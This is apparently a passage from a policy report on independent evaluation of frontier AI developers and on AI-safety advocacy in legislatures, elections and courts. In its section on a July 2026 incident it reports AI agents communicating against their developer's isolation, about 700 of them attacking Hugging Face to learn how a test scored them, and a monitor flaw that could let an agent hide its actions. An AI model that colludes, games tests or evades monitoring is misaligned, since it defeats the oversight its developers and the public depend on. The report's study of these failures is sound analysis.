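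Anyone can test a model for dangerous abilities after its release, but evaluators need earlier access if their results are to influence the decision to release it. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported giving early versions of its o3 model to the British and American government institutes and to private testers including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI says this kind of early testing began with GPT-4.

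Testing before release still misses models that a company uses only internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought" in which a model reasons before it acts. This access became more important in July. The model that did most to attack Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so testing before release would not have covered it.

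An auditor starts with the company's argument that something is safe and checks whether the evidence supports it. In May 2026, METR published two versions of a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026). The section covered the danger of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 automated AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines discussed in the updated version. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shown it a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and had answered more than two dozen questions. An auditor working this way can find a weak argument but may overlook a danger that the company's report doesn't mention.

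Investigating an incident requires the most access, because investigators have to reconstruct what happened from logs and the people who were there. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that a full investigation also trace the AI's behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the company's remedies would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

| Activity | Access it needs | Who can withdraw the access |
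|---|---|---|
| Grading companies | Public documents, and answers to questions if the company gives them | Nobody can recall what is already public, but the company can publish less in future |
| Testing models | The model itself, ideally before release or during internal use | The developer |
| Auditing safety claims | Unpublished evidence, and staff who can explain it | The developer |
| Investigating incidents | Logs, staff and preferably the model involved | The developer, except for records that the victim holds |

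### What a pass is worth

Suppose a checker examines 1,000 AI systems, of which 700 are safe and 300 are unsafe. It makes mistakes, passing 95 per cent of the safe systems and 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, so 665 safe systems and 90 unsafe ones pass. A pass therefore raises our confidence that a given system is safe from 70 per cent to 88 per cent (665 out of 755).

Now suppose the checker is captured, meaning it has come to serve the companies it should check, and it passes 80 per cent of the unsafe systems.

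| | Honest checker | Captured checker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe systems that pass | 665 | 665 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 90 | 240 |
| Chance that a system with a pass is safe | 88% | 73% |
| Chance that a system without a pass is unsafe | 86% | 63% |

A pass from the captured checker raises our confidence that a system is safe by only three points, from 70 to 73 per cent, so it is almost worthless. It does more harm if nobody knows about the capture, because people will then think that about one in eight of the systems that passed is unsafe, when the true figure is more than one in four.

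A company can get nearly the same result from honest checkers if it can choose among them. Suppose it takes a system to five honest checkers in turn and publishes only the first pass. If the checkers make their mistakes independently, an unsafe system has an 83 per cent chance of passing at least once, and nearly every safe system will pass too. After a published pass, confidence that the system is safe is then 74 per cent. Real checkers use similar methods and often miss the same faults, so trying several would help a company less than in this example. The remedy is for each company to announce every check before the check begins, so that anyone can ask about unpublished results.

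Evaluators seldom give a simple pass or fail, but the value of any reassuring finding depends on how likely the evaluator would have been to report bad news.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best example of an outside investigation so far is the one into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI requested the analysis and set the dates it would cover (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. They published their joint findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

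The three were due to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. They reported gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 records of individual agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit OpenAI added a broader set, bringing the total to roughly 1,300. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

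METR concluded that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how an automated test would score them. The test was part of the cause, since agents with impossible tasks had a reason to look for ways to cheat. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks may be impossible to complete as intended.

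METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions in advance. Six closely resembled questions that METR had proposed publicly just before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. That question was fair and its answer was useful, but it was also the one most likely to produce a finding that made OpenAI look less to blame. The investigation did not cover several questions that could have embarrassed the company.

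The investigators did not examine why OpenAI's safeguards had failed, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the planned remedies would work. Their scope also excluded two events that OpenAI had disclosed: agents already communicating without permission during training in May, and agents continuing to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

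The investigators also had limited evidence. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down, and the company said its own researchers could no longer use it either. They had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not take it directly from the company's systems. They found no sign that agents had made large changes to the records, but could not rule it out.

The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to accept the attackers' view of events. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that its agents had lied about what they found, although it saw no specific case of this.

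METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Free use is less tempting than a fee, because nobody can keep it as personal income. It still made METR dependent on OpenAI, since the investigators could not have analysed so much data in six days without it.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, out of more than 100 in the private version. At the top of the report, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from what the text mentions. METR could have refused to say this if OpenAI had hidden something important, so the statement is worth more than a general assurance of independence.

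In a footnote, METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. Any evaluator without legal powers will face the same pressure to keep companies willing to invite investigators.

The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it offers little evidence on whether OpenAI is now safer. OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but the public knows what they validated mainly from OpenAI's own account. California's attorney general, whose investigation was still open that autumn, can go further because he doesn't need OpenAI to invite him.

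### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months and can use some of its internal systems. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

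Once negotiations began, both companies were more cautious. As late as 5 October they were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The difficulty is real, because the same details of how a company trained a model may help its competitors and help show whether the model is dangerous.

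Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work inside the company. Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may publicly dispute a removal as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

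Not every evaluator at Anthropic gets these terms. The company has three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and evaluators can object publicly |
| Highest, so far only METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

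Anthropic's promise not to veto findings therefore does not cover SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Anthropic may give SecureBio better terms after this review.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The daily access is similar, but METR lacks the examiners' power. A bank cannot make its examiner leave, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change what it does. METR cannot insist on staying at Anthropic or order it to change.

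OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site assessment of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.

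The fourth, Goodfire, analyses what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but improving a company's product is a different job from checking the company for the public.

Critics complained that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff message each other. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it has to inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports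 OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

This restriction matters because a worried employee may know where to look when an outsider doesn't, and few people will raise a concern if their employer hears about the conversation first. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, readers will not learn what the employee said, but Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate.

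By early December, Anthropic had nearly kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had started a narrower pilot. Most of the results were still to come, so it was too early to judge whether either company would allow an embarrassing finding to be published.

### The White House accord and the audit laws

Both programmes also respond to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge has no legal force, and a company that breaks it risks only its reputation and the president's displeasure. A weak public commitment can also give a company a way out of a stronger one. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November pilot as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's more demanding promise.

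SB 813, a 2025 California bill, originally proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Developers with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm. This would give companies a strong reason to submit to checks, but it would also make mistaken passes more harmful. In our example, an honest checker passed 90 unsafe systems and a captured one passed 240. People harmed by those systems might find it harder to win compensation. Certifiers would also compete for developers' business, so much would depend on how readily the attorney general removed lenient ones.

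AB 1405, another Californian bill from 2025, proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public have a way to report their misconduct. Registration would make it easier to notice if the same firm kept passing systems that later failed, but it would not make auditors competent or set out what they should test.

Illinois has gone further by requiring yearly audits from 2028. A company cannot cancel these audits after a bad result, as it could with a voluntary pilot. It may still be able to choose a friendly auditor or hold back important records, so the audits' usefulness will depend largely on who qualifies as an auditor and what the auditor may demand to see.

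### Nonprofits, government institutes and paid auditors

Governments can also check AI companies. The British government's AI Security Institute employs its own technical staff to test frontier models. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need a developer's money or a donor's approval. It can also work with the security services on dangers such as biological weapons.

The institute is not a regulator, however, and generally relies on developers to give it early access. If the British government wants AI companies to invest in the country, it may hesitate to offend them. The institute also has to consider national security and its agreements with developers before it publishes. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it has enforcement powers under the AI Act.

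Commercial auditors have many more staff than nonprofits and long experience of inspecting large companies. Their weakness is that the company they examine usually pays them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Under pooled funding, many companies would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose the auditor, so an auditor could write a harsh report without losing its next job.

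| | Nonprofit evaluators | UK AI Security Institute | Commercial auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | By agreement; employee-like for METR at Anthropic | By agreement, often before release | By contract with the client |
| Power to compel | None | None of its own | None, unless a law requires the audit |
| Who pays | Mostly donors; METR takes no fee for assessments but accepts free use of models | Taxpayers | Usually the company under examination |
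| Freedom to publish | Varies from nearly free to approval required | Subject to national security and agreements | The client usually decides |

METR refuses fees, which is a good reason to trust it more than a paid auditor, but few nonprofits could afford to check every developer every year on donations. Illinois's annual audits will probably need commercial firms as well. A nonprofit could then examine a sample of the firms' reports and publish the mistakes, which would take far fewer people than doing all the audits itself. Whether nonprofits are independent enough for this work depends on more than who pays for a particular assessment.

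### Whether voluntary checks reassure more than they reveal

Companies choose their evaluators, agree on the questions with them and can end the arrangement. They can also tell customers and politicians that independent experts have examined their models. Sceptics conclude that voluntary checks are mostly good publicity. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

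An earlier pilot at OpenAI partly supports the sceptics. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary in October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The nonprofits could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

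Although the public learned little from this pilot, OpenAI learned a lot and fixed the flaws sooner than it might have without it. A private check can make a company safer even when it gives outsiders no good reason to trust the company. The objection is strongest when a company uses such a check as public evidence of its safety.

Voluntary checks have also produced findings that were uncomfortable for companies, which suggests that they do more than provide reassurance. For example, METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up increased fears of runaway AI development, and some people used it to argue for new regulation.

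Defenders of voluntary checks add that evaluators are building methods that the law can later require. Terms improved quickly during 2026, which gives this argument some support. In the summer pilot METR could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted, but by October it had the right to dispute Anthropic's redactions in public. Apollo negotiated a right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. METR also published a list of terms it wanted from developers, including private interviews with staff and timely publication. Legislators drafting an audit law can now copy clauses that at least one frontier developer has accepted, which makes it harder for other developers to claim that those clauses are unworkable.

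But a voluntary programme can also set a low standard. OpenAI hopes that its pilot will help to establish best practices for the whole industry. If legislators copy its terms, auditors may need permission to speak to most employees. Practice under voluntary terms also can't solve some of the hardest problems. If an evaluator has no right to a company's logs, nobody can test what happens when the company refuses to hand them over.

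Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amodei published a second essay around the beginning of December, listing five things he thinks AI legislation should include. Companies that support regulation in general may still resist the parts that give outsiders the most power over them. Evaluators can help by publishing what they asked to see and what each company refused. The Future of Life Institute could then grade companies on those refusals.

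## Advocacy in legislatures, elections and courts

Advocacy means arguing publicly or to officials for a particular decision, such as passing a law that makes AI companies give evaluators their logs. Without such a law, evaluators can only ask for them. Advocates do more than try to make the public worry about a danger, because they also say who should do what about it.

Much of this advocacy consists of writing documents. Over about two weeks in late summer 2025, the consumer group Public Citizen published a model state law on AI in healthcare coverage and a coalition's request that the White House budget office keep xAI's Grok chatbot out of federal agencies. It also wrote to two attorneys general and issued a press release, *OpenAI’s Nonprofit Should Not Be Allowed to Receive $100B Stake* (2025).

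Lobbying is advocacy aimed at specific legislation. Trade associations usually lobby for something that benefits their members and that others may pay for, such as a tax break. Public interest advocates seek benefits that their members and donors would share only as members of the public. Electioneering means trying to get a candidate elected or defeated. A group is lobbying when it asks senators to pass an AI bill, and electioneering when it asks voters to remove the senators who opposed the bill.

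### What makes an interest public

Citizens disagree about AI, so no advocate can claim to want what everybody wants, but some policies have majority support. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Majority support is still a poor definition of the public interest. If a faulty algorithm saves most taxpayers a little money but wrongly cuts off a few hundred disabled people, a group that defends those few is doing public-interest work.

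A more useful test is whether advocates could justify their demand to the people who would lose from it, without mentioning their own gain. A rule that every frontier developer must report serious incidents passes this test easily, because anyone might be hurt in the next incident. A rule that only one company could afford to follow looks much worse if that company pays the advocate.

An advocate can pass this test and still be wrong, because the test only concerns who is supposed to benefit. One nonprofit may sincerely want to freeze AI development to prevent a catastrophe, while another wants to speed it up to cure diseases. Both are advocates for the public interest, and choosing between them requires evidence about the danger and the cures.

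### How much a charity may lobby

American charities have to stay out of elections and keep their lobbying insubstantial, but nobody has ever fixed what that means as a percentage. Most charities can therefore choose a clearer rule, section 501(h) of the tax code, which sets a limit based on their yearly spending. This is how it works for a charity that spends $2 million:

| Part of the yearly spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
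|---|---:|---:|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| **Total: $2 million** | | **$250,000** |

A charity may spend no more than a quarter of the limit, or $62,500 here, on asking the general public to press legislators about a bill. The limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. One that spends $100 million can use only 1 per cent of its budget for lobbying. A charity that goes over the limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and can lose its tax exemption if it exceeds the limit by a wide margin over several years.

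The tax code defines lobbying narrowly, so a charity can sue a company, comment on an agency's draft regulation or publish a full and fair study of a bill without using any of its lobbying allowance.

Companies have no such limit on lobbying. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million on direct lobbying, according to Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*, which cites the campaign finance group Issue One. That is more than fifty charities could spend together if each lobbied up to the maximum, although these companies also lobby on many subjects besides AI.

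Many charities therefore add a c4, which can lobby without limit and support candidates as long as that isn't its main activity. Groups that want to spend heavily on elections add a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising but can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. A super PAC has to name its donors but a c4 generally doesn't, so if someone gives to a c4 and the c4 pays the super PAC, the public record may show only the c4's name.

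### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: Encode, Economic Security California Action and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. In California, sponsors help to develop a bill and organise support for it.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, along with many technology investors and several Democrats in Congress. They argued that it would drive developers out of California and discourage companies from releasing models openly. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for something risky.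 Newsom also had an interest in keeping a large industry in the state, but it is not publicly known how much this influenced his decision.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report favoured incident reporting, whistleblower protection and openness about safety practices, and Wiener wrote much of this into a new bill, SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had also sponsored the vetoed bill, sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

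| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish an edited copy | Publish one and follow it |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
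| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Usually report within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

The sponsors got a law, but lost the provisions that could have stopped a dangerous release. Other people's decisions explain much of their success. Newsom trusted his own experts' report more than the sponsors' first bill, and Anthropic's support made it harder to claim that no developer could accept the second. Large developers were already publishing safety plans, so SB 53 required little new of them. The sponsors' clearest contribution was to get a bill through the legislature in 2024. Newsom vetoed it, but without it he would have had much less reason to ask for the report.

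### Why 99 senators voted the same way

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the children's group Common Sense Media and many others campaigned against the ban.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with the ban's main supporter, Ted Cruz, under which the ban would have lasted five years and exempted some laws on child safety. Campaigners complained that the exemptions were too weak, and Blackburn withdrew her support. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

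Alongside nonprofits, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the ban because it would have taken away their states' powers. Blackburn also had a local reason to oppose it, since Tennessee had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. The vote count also overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he could see that he had lost.

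The campaign also had the advantage that blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that a bill must pass both chambers and survive a presidential veto, so a determined opponent has several chances to stop it or weaken it. This usually helps the industry, but in July 2025 it helped the nonprofits. Their victory didn't settle the matter, because in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

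### How Facebook's job adverts reached a regulator

European advocates have had some success by giving regulators evidence rather than proposing bills. Global Witness, a campaigning nonprofit based in London, bought job adverts on Facebook without targeting either sex, so Facebook's algorithm chose who saw them. In a British test published in 2021, 96 per cent of the people who saw an advert for mechanics were men, and 95 per cent of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women.

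Global Witness repeated the test in other countries. In 2023 Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights organisation took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public equality body. In February 2025 the institute ruled that Meta, which owns Facebook, had discriminated by gender in how it showed job adverts.

The link between the research and the ruling is unusually clear. A woman who never sees an advert doesn't know that she missed it, so the institute was unlikely to hear about the problem from individual complaints. But the ruling was not binding and could not force Meta to change its algorithm.

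The European AI & Society Fund's *Closing the expertise gap* cites the job adverts case and research on Grok's sexualised images of women and children as examples of civil society leading regulators to act. The fund and its partner, Civitates, pay for the work of more than 80 organisations in this area, so they have an interest in crediting civil society. In the Grok case, victims and journalists were also complaining publicly, so it is harder to judge how much the researchers contributed. The report also says that too few groups have the technical skills for such work, and suggests the EU could fund more of it with the fees and fines it collects from large online platforms.

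### What money bought in the 2026 midterms

The American congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in which two large networks of political committees fought each other over AI. One, Leading the Future, wants a single, light set of federal rules to replace state laws. The other, Public First, wants stricter oversight and was founded by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. NDTV Profit reports the spending and results, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports the sums raised.

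| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave about half |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

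The safety-minded network spent more, which few people would have predicted a year earlier. Both sides relied on money from AI, so this was not a contest between charities and industry. The industry's side also extended beyond one network. Meta had its own super PAC, and Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in total, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

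Leading the Future's record of 41 wins out of 48 is weak evidence of what its money achieved, even though it looks far better than Public First's, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. A committee that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95 per cent chance of winning without its help, and eight who each had a 50 per cent chance, would expect 42 winners even if its money had no effect. The count may also have fallen slightly since NDTV Profit reported it, because two of the races were still undecided at the time.

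Leading the Future lost most of the competitive races it spent money on. It and a closely linked committee spent over $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina who lost a seat her party had expected to keep. But Democrats won almost everywhere that autumn, and candidates with no connection to AI also lost. The Democrats' success helped Public First, whose Democratic candidates did better than its Republican ones, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* (2026).

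Campaign spending is more likely to have an effect in the primaries, in which each party chooses its candidates, because fewer people vote and many don't know the candidates. Both networks put much of their effort there. The most expensive race was that of Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, who lost in June despite the $15 million Public First spent supporting him.

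The attack may still have helped Bores at first. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reports that Bores was far from the front of the field when Leading the Future named him as its first target, and that the attention gave him a boost. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before then. Calvin is on Bores's side of the argument, but his account fits Weigel's.

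The victory also cost the winners future donations. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned gift of another $25 million, and Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again.

A committee can also win a race and then fail to get the policy it wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and supported state AI rules that the committee's donors oppose. Critics think the committee's real aim was to frighten legislators who hadn't yet taken a position. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project called it intimidation in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If they are right, some bills would never be introduced, and those are very hard to count.

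### Data centres are not AI risk

Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres in the same elections, and candidates in Texas and Ohio won after campaigning on people's unease about them. These results don't necessarily show support for AI safety laws, because someone may vote against a data centre over electricity bills, water or noise and have no opinion on whether anyone can control a superintelligent system.

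The exit polls do not separate AI from data centres very well. One covered both in a single question, and 56 per cent of voters said they were "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. NBC's found that two-thirds expected AI itself to do society more harm than good, but the harm they had in mind could have been unemployment, deepfakes or extinction. Rob Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the swing against the Republicans, though Pew's poll before the election ranked it much lower.

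The new Congress has more members who know and care about AI regulation, including Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, but it will still struggle to pass a strong law. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of the 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

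Wiblin suggests that advocates start with actions that a presidential veto cannot easily stop. Congress can question company staff under oath, refuse to confirm officials and add provisions to bills the president needs, such as the annual defence budget. It can also pass measures that both parties already like, perhaps including protection for whistleblowers. He doubts this will be enough, and expects stronger laws to pass only after another shock like the attack on Hugging Face. He wants people to draft those laws now, while they have time to think.

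Waiting for a better bill can delay regulation, a problem advocates had already debated in June 2026 over a federal bill known as GAAIA. The policy writer Anton Leicht thought that passing it would at least begin to build the federal capacity to govern AI, and that holding out for a better bill from a Democratic Congress would waste time. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* replied that the debate might make little difference, because party leaders would decide and neither side's leaders seemed keen. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success just before an election.

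### Four nonprofits ask a court to freeze frontier AI

Nonprofits can bypass legislators by going to court. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, in San Francisco. They want an immediate order barring all five from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. The order would also stop work on AI that improves itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*. People could keep using existing chatbots.

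The complaint claims that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Much of the complaint's evidence comes from the companies themselves. It cites the attack on Hugging Face, executives' warnings, and a document that Anthropic filed with the financial regulator two days earlier. In that document, Anthropic acknowledged that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

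The legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Despite its name, the law covers more than harm between competitors. Justice Evans (2023), in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, explained that it lets people sue over breaches of other laws, and that a practice can be unfair even when no other law forbids it.

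The nonprofits accuse the companies of violating three California public policies: developers should build frontier AI safely, businesses should not create a public nuisance, and nobody should enter computer systems without authorisation. A public nuisance is a harm to the health or comfort of a whole community, such as fumes from a factory. SB 53 arguably expresses the policy on frontier AI. Advocates had to weaken that law in 2025, but it may now be useful to them in a way few people expected.

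The nonprofits must first show that they have standing, meaning a sufficient stake of their own in the dispute. Until 2004 anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the public. Californian voters then limited such suits to people who have "lost money or property" because of the practice.

In the *Aetna* case, California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet that condition by diverting staff time to respond to a harmful practice, because such time can count as lost property. An insurer had threatened doctors who sent patients outside its network. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time advising its members and writing to regulators, and said that some of this time would otherwise have gone to other work. To qualify, an organisation must have had a genuine mission before the dispute began, the practice must threaten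 that mission, and the resources spent responding to it must be separate from those spent on the lawsuit.

Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the four nonprofits follow this route by claiming they had to divert resources from other planned work. Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, could point to projects it put off. The Alliance for Secure AI may find this harder, because it exists to deal with advanced AI and the companies can ask what it would otherwise have done with the money. Each group will need records as specific as the doctors' figure of 200 hours.

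The plaintiffs have little to gain financially, because they can't get damages under this law. They could win a court order, but the obstacles are large. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey who represents them, claims in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* that it is "patently illegal" for a company to sell products it knows are unsafe in any respect. That claim is too broad as stated, since cars and kitchen knives are unsafe in some respects and can legally be sold. A judge will probably want to know how likely the harm is, and an executive's guess of one in four is weak evidence of that.

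The companies can also point out that California's legislature considered a ban on dangerous releases in SB 1047, but the state ended up with a law that has no such ban. A judge granting the order would also have to define "more capable", and even METR and Epoch AI find capability hard to measure. A new model might be better at mathematics but worse at hacking than the one before it.

As of mid-November, no judge had ordered anything in the case. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building new* described it as a request to limit future development. The companies had not yet answered it in court, and Meta declined to comment to reporters.

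State governments have brought similar cases with fewer obstacles, since an attorney general generally doesn't have to show a financial loss. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes two. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The next month, eight states sued OpenAI over harm to users and also want to bar it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

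Nonprofits can avoid the problem of standing by representing someone whom a product has clearly hurt. The Tech Justice Law Project helped a mother sue Character.AI and Google after her teenage son, who had become dependent on a chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let all but one of her claims proceed and treated the chatbot as a product, according to *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Dinçer, 2025). Dinçer works for the project, but the ruling is public. Such a case is much more likely to succeed than a request to freeze an industry, but it cannot prevent a first catastrophe, because somebody has to be hurt before anyone can sue.

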